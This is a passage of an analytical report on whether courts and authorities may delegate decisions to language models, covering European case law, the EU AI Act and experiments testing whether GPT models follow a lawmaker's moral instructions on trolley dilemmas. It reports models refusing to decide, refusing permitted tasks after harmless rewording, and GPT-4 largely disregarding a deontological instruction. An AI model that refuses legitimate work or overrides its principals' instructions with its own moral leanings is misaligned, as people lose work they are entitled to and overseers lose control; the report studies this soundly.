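In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law, arguing that authorities would give up their power to set rules, particularly if the algorithms were self-learning. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018, because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria the responsible authority had defined in advance.

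The Council relied on several safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, explain its main features. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on the algorithm. Anyone affected can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying on the algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health data. The authority must also control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person concerned. The Council therefore concluded that a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

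A language model usually does not change while a court or authority is using it, because its training has finished. It might therefore comply with the ban on self-revision, at least until the vendor replaces it. The other conditions would be harder to meet. Nobody defined in advance how the model should weigh a lung disease against a son's need for the flat, and no authority could explain in detail how it did so. The eviction file also contains health data. On this reasoning, the model could not be the only basis for an authority's decision, but it could still be used for advice.

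### When a score counts as the decision

Much then depends on what separates advice from a decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision.

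The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that had referred the case said that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court also found that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and on that reading SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had not taken the decision.

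How often a human departs from the machine's advice is thus important evidence under the Luxembourg ruling, while the American justices thought it irrelevant. If judges adopted nearly every draft that a model produced, a party could argue that the draft was the decision. Article 22 would not necessarily forbid this, since the EU or a member state may authorise automated decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. But a lawmaker would have to give that authorisation, and a court's decision to buy the model would not be enough. The ruling does not fit courts perfectly, because it concerned private contracts and did not define "strongly", and because data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts in their judicial work.

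### What the EU AI Act permits in court

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Point 8(a) of its Annex III (European Union, 2024) classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete case. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the outcome.

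The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these provisions to examples. A tool is high-risk if it drafts the reasoning or the decision, even in small claims, or if it reads the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. If a judge has written the judgment herself, a tool is exempt if it polishes her style, or if it compares her finished draft with the file and points out factual questions she has overlooked, without suggesting the answers. Simple transcription of hearings is outside the high-risk category altogether. The Commission looks at a system as a whole, so a vendor cannot avoid the duties by splitting a drafting tool into harmless-looking modules.

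In these examples, a tool used before the judge decides tends to be high-risk, while one that checks or polishes a finished draft tends to be exempt. However, the Commission also treats a tool as high-risk if it drafts reasons for a result the judge has already chosen. By these criteria, the tool that writes tentative rulings in Los Angeles would be high-risk in Europe.

In their 2026 study of doctrine, Engel and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act currently makes it illegal to delegate legal cases outright to models. They cite no article, and the Act's text does not quite support them. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, does not include automated judging. The Act's clearest statement on the question is in *Recital 61* (2024), under which AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts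 interpret it, but does not create a prohibition by itself.

Article 14 comes closer, because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and to disregard or override its output. But it does not require them to decide each case, so it might be enough for a clerk to monitor thousands of automatic payment orders and intervene in a few. Read literally, point 8(a) covers systems that "assist" a judge, which arguably excludes a system that replaces her. A purposive reading, supported by the recital, covers both.

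The duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including those in court, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A European court that let a model decide alone today would be more likely to violate its national constitution, Article 22 of the GDPR or the right to an independent and impartial tribunal than the AI Act.

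The AI Act gives public authorities even less guidance. Point 8(a) covers only judicial authorities and similar dispute resolution, though other entries on the list cover some official decisions, such as those on welfare benefits. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* lists questions that the Act does not directly address, including the legal basis for automated administrative decisions, the use of AI where officials have discretion, and the conditions for outside suppliers. Member states must answer these questions in their own law.

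### A moral instruction to machines: the German accident rule

The German parliament has already legislated how machines must handle a moral choice. In 2021 it permitted driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, and section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) sets requirements for their accident-avoidance systems. These systems must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If a system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take into account how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

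The rule builds on the work of an ethics commission that the transport minister set up under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. In 2017 the commission published 20 rules for automated driving. It accepted damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and it rejected any distinction between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It thought nobody could write a satisfactory general rule for true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another.

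The commission struggled most with whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, in line with the German constitutional bar on weighing lives, but added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. The members acknowledged that they had not fully agreed on this and recommended further study. The commission also held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them, which suggests that a car may not save its passengers by sacrificing a pedestrian.

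Parliament settled some of this. A car must hit a parked van rather than a child, and it may not favour a young cyclist over an old one. But section 1e has no rule on whether the number of people at risk matters, or on how to weigh passengers against bystanders. It also leaves open how to compare a small risk of death with a near-certain serious injury.

Suppose a car's brakes fail. If it goes left, each of three pedestrians has a 10% risk of dying. If it goes right, a single cyclist has a 20% risk. One engineer programs the car to minimise the sum of these risks, which is 0.3 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so the car steers towards the cyclist. Another engineer minimises the highest risk that any one person has to bear, which is 0.1 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so her car steers towards the pedestrians. Both rules give priority to human life and ignore personal characteristics, so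 both seem to comply with section 1e, even though the engineers have made opposite moral choices.

Under the essentiality doctrine, one could argue that parliament should have made this choice itself, though one could reply that such situations are extremely rare and that the main task is to avoid accidents. The rule is still a useful precedent because it binds the manufacturer before the car drives, and a public authority must approve the vehicle. A legislator could regulate models used in court in the same way, but hardship would be harder to regulate because it requires balancing, not just leaving a cyclist's age out of the calculation.

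### Scope, procedure and review

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for general lessons on delegation. He considers using AI to govern AI, for example to set the thresholds at which a developer must test a system for dangerous abilities, and calls his analysis preliminary. But he starts from a problem similar to the one in this report. Agencies know more about their field than the legislators who create them and the judges who review them, and they can drift from their purpose, yet legislators have delegated to them within limits.

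He recommends delegating for specific and limited purposes and keeping some decisions, such as those on critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or at least under close human direction. In housing law, parliament might let a model propose short extensions for tenants with a documented illness but leave every decision that ends a sick person's tenancy to a judge.

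Procedurally, agencies must consider all the evidence, give reasons and hear the people affected. Caputo values participation partly because those people know things that the decision-maker doesn't. The landlady and the tenant could comment on a model's proposal before the judge decides. The landlady might point out that the model has overlooked an empty flat on the ground floor of the same building.

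Review is the hardest part to transfer. Judges who cannot assess an agency's science can still check whether it considered the evidence and explained itself, and American law requires an agency to give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of later. This works partly because poor reasoning suggests a poorly considered decision, but a model's draft can be polished even when the decision was poorly considered. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's inner workings, and for monitoring the steps it writes down before it answers, will eventually show more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an agency's. Until then, an appeal court would have to rerun the file with the lung disease removed to see whether the decision changes.

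## Testing GPT on moral dilemmas with and without instructions from the lawmaker

Engel and colleagues changed the instruction rather than a fact in the file. They gave 41 moral dilemmas to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-o3-mini, first without guidance and then with each of three principles that a legislator might lay down, and collected 65,575 answers. This design is close to a reversal test, in which the law changes and a faithful agent's decisions change with it.

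### Why runaway trolleys

Most of the dilemmas are versions of the *trolley problem*, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the bystander version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. A *utilitarian* pulls the lever because that saves the most lives. On the *deontological* view, as the experiment uses the term, nobody may trade one life against others, however many there are.

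Engel and colleagues do not expect any legal system to let a model make such decisions soon. They chose these dilemmas as a proof of concept because researchers have studied them for decades, the two conflicting principles are simple enough to turn into instructions, and data exist on what people choose. They argue that if a model ignores a clear principle even here, that is a warning for more ordinary legal tasks, and that if it follows the principle, there is less to worry about.

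The warning is easier to accept than the reassurance. A model could follow a ban on trading lives and still be poor at deciding whether a tenant's lung disease outweighs someone else's year of sleeping on a sofa, because that conflict is a matter of degree. Training data also probably contains a great deal about trolley problems and much less about any particular hardship clause.

### The instructions and the human benchmark

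In each run, a model read one vignette, chose between intervening and doing nothing, and gave a reason. The baseline prompt named no principle.

The deontological instruction followed German constitutional law. It described human dignity as absolute, prohibited using a person as a mere means, and said that the number of lives that could be saved was irrelevant. The much shorter utilitarian instruction told the model to save as many lives as possible. The balancing instruction reused most of the dignity text but called dignity a "flexible boundary" and said that both the intention behind a decision and the number of lives saved should count.

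The researchers repeated each prompt to get a distribution of answers. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they also varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *xᵢ*, which the software turns into a probability:

*pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ/τ)*

Here *τ* is the temperature. Suppose the model has only two options and scores "intervene" one point higher than "do nothing". With these same scores, it intervenes 81% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 but only 68% at 1.3. In the baseline, GPT-3.5's intervention rate fell from 55% at 0.7 to 51% at 1.3, while GPT-4's showed no steady trend. An intervention rate therefore depends partly on the temperature, and 100 answers from one model are not equivalent to the views of 100 people.

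Fourteen of the human figures come from experiments that John Mikhail published in 2002. Most of the others come from "Absurd Trolley Problems", a game on the website neal.fun. Its players choose to take part and may not represent any country's population. Some of its dilemmas are jokes. In one, the trolley is heading for five lobsters and pulling the lever diverts it toward a cat. In another, saving a man's life makes your Amazon package late.

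Mikhail's dilemmas are more sober, but some of his samples are tiny. The benchmark for pushing a man off a footbridge comes from two people, neither of whom would have done it. A very similar vignette, in which a man throws a bystander in front of a train, has a larger sample, with 6 of 59 people in favour. Another benchmark looks odd because only 6 of 20 people would throw a switch that would save five men and harm nobody. Perhaps the original question measured something other than willingness to act.

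### Choices without an instruction

On average, people intervened in 52% of cases and GPT in 64%. The GPT figure pools models with very different rates. GPT-3.5, which supplied 60% of the baseline answers, intervened in about 54% of cases, almost as often as people did. GPT-4 intervened in 79% and GPT-o3-mini in 76%.

GPT-3.5's answers appear close to people's partly because the main analysis counts a refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene. GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 24% of its answers. When it did decide, it intervened about 70% of the time.

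A model could also match the human average while disagreeing about nearly every dilemma, so Engel and colleagues checked whether GPT intervened more often in the cases where people did. When the human rate was 10 percentage points higher in one dilemma than in another, GPT's rate was on average only about 3 points higher. GPT either distinguished between the dilemmas much less than people did or did so on other grounds.

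The researchers report that the gap between 52% and 64% is highly significant, but their main test overstates the precision of the human average. It compares 20,498 GPT answers with 20,498 human values, although the dataset has only 41 human values, one per vignette, and repeats them. If the 41 vignettes are meant to represent moral dilemmas in general, the standard error of the human average is about 0.27/√41, or 4 percentage points, before allowing for GPT's own variation between dilemmas. The 12-point gap is then suggestive, and the gaps of roughly 25 points for GPT-4 and GPT-o3-mini are more convincing. Testing more dilemmas would make the comparison more precise. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, by Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, used over 600 trolley problems to study the reasoning that models write out.

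It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects utilitarian reasoning, because the analysis counts every intervention as a utilitarian choice. In four of the vignettes, pulling the lever kills more people than it saves. In one of these, it saves your best friend but kills five strangers. A model that pulled the lever in these cases would be counted as utilitarian, although it might only tend to intervene.

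In a separate set of 820 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated how many people would intervene, on a scale from 0 ("almost none") to 6 ("almost all"). Their estimates averaged 3.83, compared with a human benchmark average of 3.27, so together they underestimated how often people refuse to trade lives. The error came from GPT-3.5, which averaged 4.41. GPT-4 averaged 3.24, almost matching the benchmark, though its estimates for individual dilemmas could still be wrong.

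Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT "deliberately imposes its (utilitarian) will", because it intervened more often than it estimated people would. That conclusion reads a lot into the data, since the estimates and the choices came from separate runs and nobody had told the models to decide as most people would. Ignorance of what people generally choose does not explain the gap, at least for GPT-4. A prompt asking it to follow the majority might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not include one.

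### What the instructions changed

The table gives the share of answers in which each model intervened. The GPT-3.5 rates marked "about" follow from the pooled averages and the rates of the other two models.

| Model | Deontological | No instruction | Balancing | Utilitarian | Utilitarian minus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.169 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 0.134 | 0.758 | 0.726 | 0.818 | 0.684 |
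| GPT-3.5 | about 0.14 | about 0.54 | about 0.11 | about 0.82 | about 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, refusals | 0.691 | 0.240 | 0.802 | 0.054 | – |

The last column is a simple measure of responsiveness, *R = p(intervene | utilitarian) − p(intervene | deontological)*. A model unaffected by the instructions would score 0. GPT-4 scores 0.169, which is fairly close to 0. It intervened in 70% of cases even when its prompt prohibited any trading of lives. GPT-o3-mini scores 0.684.

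No model could score 1 by following the instructions. A utilitarian should leave the lever alone in the four vignettes where pulling it kills more people than it saves. In at least six others, pulling it saves lives and kills nobody, so someone who refuses to trade lives can still pull it. An agent that followed both instructions perfectly would score at most about 37/41 − 6/41, or 0.76. GPT-o3-mini did well compared with that maximum. Under the deontological instruction, it intervened at a rate of 0.134, close to 6/41 (0.146), although the average doesn't show whether it intervened in those six cases.

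The deontological instruction produced nearly all of the change in GPT-o3-mini's decisions. Without guidance, the model already intervened in 76% of cases, so the utilitarian instruction had little left to change. Following an instruction that goes against a model's own tendency is a harder test of fidelity, which GPT-o3-mini passed and GPT-4 mostly failed.

Under the deontological instruction, GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 69% of its answers and chose to do nothing in only about 17%. These refusals help make it look as responsive as GPT-o3-mini by the same subtraction. Excluding refusals, it intervened in roughly 44% of its decisions under the deontological instruction and 87% under the utilitarian one, a difference of 0.43. Even this figure is unreliable, because GPT-3.5 may have refused mainly in the hardest cases.

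In a trolley case, refusing has the same result as doing nothing, since the five people die either way. But in court, a model that refuses to decide about the sick tenant neither postpones his eviction nor allows it, and the judge still has to decide the whole case. Whether a decision aid should refuse is a separate design question, but counting refusals as obedience to the lawmaker makes a model look more faithful than it is.

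Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found the same problem when he repeated a different trolley experiment. The original study had reported that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers. Himmelreich traced this to the question "Should I…?", which triggered safety refusals because it asked for advice. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, 99% of GPT-4o's answers were utilitarian. So a change of wording that no legislator would notice can affect the model's answers more than a principle does.

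### The trouble with balancing

Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT-o3-mini does not respond to the instruction to balance, because its intervention rate barely changed, from 0.758 to 0.726. With the same instruction, GPT-4's rate rose to 0.889, even higher than under the instruction to save as many lives as possible.

These figures do not prove that either model failed to balance dignity against the number of lives. Under the instruction both count, but it does not specify how much, so it gives no correct answer. Someone who takes dignity seriously could weigh one life against five and still pull the lever. The instruction also states that dignity is not absolute, which a model could interpret mainly as permission to intervene.

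Finding the model's tipping point would be more informative, and the vignettes already include a version of the bystander case with four people on the other track instead of one. A model that balances might divert the trolley to save five people when one would die but hesitate when four would die, a difference that the average over all 41 dilemmas cannot show.

Since the hardship clause also requires balancing, this is the experiment's most important gap for the eviction case.

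### Three cases up close

In the bystander case, GPT-4 pulled the lever every time, whatever the instruction. GPT-o3-mini never pulled it under the deontological instruction, but pulled it in 96% of its answers under the balancing instruction. GPT-3.5 did not pull the lever in 51% of its answers under the deontological instruction, compared with 20% without instruction.

The *footbridge* case changes how the one person dies. Frank is standing on a bridge over the track next to a large man with a backpack. He can stop the train and save the five only by pushing the man in front of it. Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. The doctrine of double effect offers a justification for this difference, which is that the bystander foresees a death as a side effect of diverting the train, whereas Frank uses the man's death as his means of stopping it.

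In this dilemma, the instructions strongly affected GPT-4's answers. Without an instruction, it refused to decide in half of its answers, chose to do nothing in 44% and chose to push the man in about 6%. Under the deontological instruction, it never chose to push him. The utilitarian instruction raised the rate to 80%, and the balancing instruction raised it to 100%, although balancing ought to protect the man at least as much as saving the most lives does. GPT-3.5 chose to do nothing in every answer under the utilitarian instruction, although that instruction required pushing the man. GPT-o3-mini responded only to the deontological instruction, under which it never chose to push him.

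GPT-4 therefore followed the ban on trading lives completely in the footbridge dilemma and not at all in the lever dilemma. Its average of 0.702 does not show this difference. A court that had tested the ban only on footbridge cases would have considered GPT-4 faithful and wrongly expected it to follow the ban in the lever dilemma.

In the *transplant* case, which Engel and colleagues consider more realistic, a surgeon can save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one and distributing her organs. They report that GPT-4 almost always intervened. GPT-o3-mini usually did nothing when given no instruction (72%) or the balancing instruction (76%). It always did nothing under the deontological instruction and always intervened under the utilitarian one. The researchers take this as a hint that newer models respond better to realistic dilemmas.

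The wording of the vignette makes that hard to judge. The researchers added a sentence about a lever so that the models could answer every dilemma in the same format. In the published transplant text it reads "If you pull the lever, Bob will do nothing", so intervening would spare the healthy patient. A footnote gives a different example, in which pulling the lever saves five patients. If GPT-4 took the published text literally, it protected the healthy woman every time, because it always intervened. GPT-o3-mini's answers fit the opposite reading better, because it intervened when told to save the most lives. The human benchmark for this case, 6 of 19 people, is also too small to support a firm conclusion.

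### Other vendors, other tendencies

OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the results are weak evidence of what a court would get from OpenAI today. They do show that a leading developer's models could be hard to instruct. Engel and colleagues point out that nothing in the public documentation would have revealed the ways in which this was so.

The follow-up to this experiment was the four-model one that Engel reported in 2026, in which Claude seldom sacrificed anyone in the footbridge and transplant cases. It also tested how Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral responded to the three principles. Gemini responded well to both the deontological and the utilitarian instruction, Mistral responded somewhat, and Llama hardly changed. It was hard to get Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds.

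Engel concludes that realignment is possible, but his account gives no model versions, sample sizes or exact rates, and three dilemmas are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Still, GPT-4 and Claude resisted nearly opposite instructions. A legislator who wanted an absolute ban on trading lives would have had more trouble with GPT-4, and one who wanted to save the most lives would have had more trouble with Claude.

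No published study appears to have repeated the whole 2025 design, with its 41 vignettes, human benchmark and four conditions, on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest study, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026, *CORDA*) gave 90 dilemmas to ten smaller *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They tested each model without guidance and then with a ranked list of rules. One list puts avoiding direct physical harm to humans above reducing the number of humans harmed, so it prohibits pushing the man off the footbridge. Another puts reducing total harm first, which requires pushing him. The scoring gives each rule more weight than all the rules below it combined.

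Such rankings have an advantage over the balancing instruction because they determine which action is correct. They also distinguish models that follow a ranking from models whose default happens to match it. Singh and colleagues call the second group "value-coincident".

Without instructions, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm first, unlike GPT-4 and GPT-o3-mini in the 2025 experiment. All ten responded to the ranked lists, but several did not consistently follow simple priorities such as humans over animals. Most scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the list put direct harm first, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when it put total harm first. These ranges are not strictly comparable because the models' defaults already satisfy some lists better than others. Singh and colleagues also count refusals as inaction, which favours models that refuse when the rules prohibit acting.

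Larger models from 2026 also differ. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five reached the same verdict on 79 scenarios, but on the other 21 agreement was close to chance. GPT-5.5 labelled its own answers deontological more often than the other models did, in 41% to 45% of cases, so the utilitarian leaning of GPT-4 is not a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. Self-chosen labels are weak evidence, though, and Madur wrote the scenarios himself without review by ethicists.

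GPT-o3-mini is a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Engel and colleagues suggest that such models may raise fewer concerns than their predecessors. To see whether reasoning changes moral verdicts, Madur compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off (or, for Gemini, at a low and a minimal level). The verdict changed in only 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, and in 9% for Qwen3.5. So more reasoning alone does little to change a model's moral tendencies. It could still help a model follow a principle set by somebody else, but Madur did not test this.

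Models also diverge from one another or from people on dilemmas other than trolley cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that several prominent models departed starkly from human priorities when choosing which patient should receive a kidney. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of 100 everyday dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything the user asked. Grok might therefore look highly responsive in an experiment like the 2025 test of lawmakers' instructions, even if it also obeyed people with no authority to change the law.

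### Stronger means than a prompt

Engel and colleagues tried to correct the models only by stating a principle. They acknowledge that they did not give examples of correct decisions, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or fine-tune the models on a representative set of decided cases. Examples and fine-tuning might work especially well for balancing, because a set of decisions can show how much weight each side deserves, which an abstract principle does not. The 2025 results therefore show the limits of one mild method. GPT-4 might have followed a ban on trading lives if the prompt had included ten decided cases.

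Researchers have since tried changing a model's internal activity directly, a method called *activation steering*. They record the activity while the model answers neutrally, and again while it answers under an instruction such as "reason like a Kantian". The difference between the two recordings is a steering vector, which they can later add to the model's activity without repeating the instruction.

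*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applied separate steering vectors, made from Kantian and utilitarian answers, to three open-weight models and found that the two were interchangeable. The vectors therefore probably capture something the two kinds of answers share, perhaps a habit of arguing from principles, rather than the choice between the frameworks, which a legislator needs to control.

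*Where Paths Split* (2026) looks for the places inside a model where it turns towards deontological or utilitarian reasoning, and adjusts the model there. The researchers measure success by how likely the model is to pick the word "deontological" or "utilitarian" for its own perspective, partly because it is difficult to quantify how utilitarian a free-text answer is. But a model can describe its reasoning as deontological and still decide to push the man off the bridge, so a court would have to test the decisions themselves. The court could use these methods only on models whose inner workings it can access, not on those it can reach only through the vendor's interface, which is how Engel and colleagues accessed theirs.

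## Whose moral convictions a model should match, and how well models match them

The trolley experiment compared the models' choices first with people's choices and then with what an instruction required. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other, so anyone who wants a model to carry out "our" moral convictions has to decide whose convictions those are and who has the authority to state them.

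### Four standards that can disagree

Majority opinion today is the simplest standard, because a survey can measure it. Another is the opinion people would hold after hearing the facts and deliberating over both sides' arguments. A court could also look to the convictions the legislator has expressed in law, or to the constitution, which limits what the legislator may enact.

People's first reactions can differ from their considered opinions even in trolley problems. Engel and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelman and Kreps in which people found pulling the lever less acceptable when they saw the footbridge case alongside it. A survey that asked only about the lever would have made the public look more utilitarian than one that presented both cases.

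Enacted law can differ from public opinion for decades. The British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder in the 1960s, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. A sentencing model that matched public opinion would have continued to impose a penalty that Parliament had abolished.

The public's moral convictions also differ from country to country. Engel and colleagues cite the *Moral Machine* study, in which participants from individualistic cultures were more likely to make the utilitarian choice than participants from collectivist ones. A model may match the majority in one country but not in the country whose law the court applies.

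In some areas, the law refers judges to public opinion. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, gives examples from the common law, such as the "reasonable person" in accident cases and the "contemporary community standards" by which American courts decide whether speech is obscene. There, a good survey is evidence of what the law requires. The hardship clause in the eviction case does not refer judges to public opinion, so public opinion is at most one indication of what "hardship" means.

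Engel and colleagues accept that the law sometimes has good reasons not to mirror popular views. But they insist that democratically legitimate bodies, not the designers of language models, must make that choice. Enacted law is therefore the normal standard for a court, as long as it is constitutional.

### The hijacked aircraft

In the German aviation security case, a law passed by parliament conflicted with the constitution. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank before eventually landing. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that somebody would use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence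 minister or their deputy could give the order.

Six frequent flyers challenged the provision. They were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the court agreed with them on two grounds. It held that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in what legally counted as disaster relief, and that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others. The full court revisited the question of military weapons in 2012, but section 14(3) remained void.

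The judges rejected several arguments for the provision. When told that the people on board were doomed anyway, they answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and that nobody on the ground could usually be sure the passengers were doomed. They called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may only use constitutional means to do so.

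The court held that shooting down an aircraft to save a larger number of people does not violate human dignity if the aircraft is unmanned or carries only the attackers, because attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it at any time. This part of the provision failed only because the federation lacked the power to enact it. In early 2026 an amendment explicitly allowed the armed forces to shoot down unmanned aircraft, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2026).

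These distinctions would make a good test for a model. It should refuse to authorise an attack on a hijacked airliner full of passengers, a case that a model that only counts lives would get wrong. If the only people on board are two attackers, it should not refuse merely because they would die, as a model that has learned "never kill anyone to save others" would.

If a model had advised the defence minister in the summer of 2005, when section 14(3) was in force, and had been faithful only to the statute, it would have recommended the order and helped the state violate the constitution. A legislator can only give instructions within its powers, so an agent cannot justify an unconstitutional act by pointing to the statute.

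But a model should not ignore every statute it classifies as unconstitutional either. Even German judges may not do that. Under Article 100 of the Basic Law, a court that is convinced a statute is unconstitutional must suspend the case and refer the question to the Constitutional Court. Similarly, a decision aid could apply the statute, point out the possible conflict and let the judge decide whether to refer the case. There would be time for this in the eviction case but not in a hijacking, which is a further reason to settle such questions in advance.

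In October 2016 German television showed *Terror*, a courtroom film about a pilot who shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board before it can crash into a stadium holding 70,000. Viewers heard the prosecution and the defence, then voted on the verdict. Popular opinion seems to have favoured the pilot, since 86.9% of those who voted in Germany chose to acquit him, according to DW's *Hero or murderer?* (2016).

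The vote is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears. The voters chose to take part, and listening to two speeches involves very little deliberation. They also answered a different question from the court's, which was whether parliament may authorise such killings in advance. The court expressly left open how criminal law should treat a person who carries one out, so someone could consistently acquit the pilot and want section 14(3) struck down.

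Politicians have disagreed about it too. Franz Josef Jung said as defence minister in 2007 that he would order a hijacked passenger aircraft to be shot down despite the ruling. In May 2026 the government called the legal position clear and said it would not shoot one down, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Berlin würde entführtes Passagierflugzeug nicht abschießen* (2026).

### One answer or the spread of opinion

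Even if a court wanted a model to match public opinion, it would have to decide what matching means when the public disagrees. Suppose 60% of citizens would let the sick tenant stay another year and 40% would not. The model could postpone the eviction every time, as the majority would, or it could postpone it in 60% of its runs to reproduce the split in opinion.

Let *p* be the share of citizens who hold the majority view. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen citizen with probability *p*, here 60%. A model that matches the spread agrees with probability

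*p² + (1 − p)²*

because both may favour postponement or both may oppose it. With a 60/40 split, this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. Matching the spread always produces less agreement with individual citizens unless the public is evenly split or unanimous. The difference is largest at 75/25, where the rates are 75% and 62.5%.

Equal treatment also favours giving one answer. If two tenants have identical files, a model that varies its answers to match a 60/40 split in opinion has a 48% chance of treating them differently (*2p(1 − p)*, where *p* = 0.6). No difference between the cases would explain why one tenant lost. Human judges disagree too, but legal systems regard that as a defect.

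On the other hand, if every court used a model that gave the majority answer, a view held by 40% of citizens would never prevail. It might also disappear from the case law, and higher courts would lose the conflicting rulings that often prompt them to reconsider a question. Respect for disagreement is therefore a reason to preserve the range of views. A model that decides alone has to choose between always giving the majority answer and drawing lots, which preserves that range but leaves the outcome of each litigant's case to chance. A decision aid can avoid this choice by telling the judge that opinion is divided roughly 60 to 40. She then gets the same information in every identical case and makes the decision herself.

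Miller's work on community standards shows another weakness of majority answers. Suppose three citizens each accept a range of extensions in the eviction case. The first accepts anything from one to six months, the second from two to three, and the third from four to five. If a court put each length to a vote, two citizens would accept two and a half months and two would accept four and a half, but only one would accept three and a half, so the landlady would have to tolerate a short delay or a long one but not one in between.

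Miller studies rules that avoid this by combining the lower limits and the upper limits separately. The *median rule* takes the middle lower limit, here two months, and the middle upper limit, here five, so every extension between two and five months is acceptable. A model that learned the majority answer to each case in isolation could reproduce the incoherent pattern, and a court that saw only one case at a time might never notice.

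### Agreement falls as people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely models reproduce the spread of human opinion. Its *Moral Dilemma Dataset* pairs 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum with 51,776 judgments by forum members. People on the forum describe a conflict and ask others whether they were in the wrong, for example in not paying for a brother's graduate studies.

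Because models were probably trained on much of the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from there. They then gave each dilemma to a model once for each human judgment and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 60% of people found an action acceptable and the model did so in 90% of its runs, the difference was 30 percentage points.

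The test covered ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families. The best GPT models, among them GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, differed from people by 25 points on average, and the Claude models by 28. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced the difference to 22. The models' answers were close to people's where at least 90% of the forum agreed, but where opinion was almost evenly divided, the difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pooled answers. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

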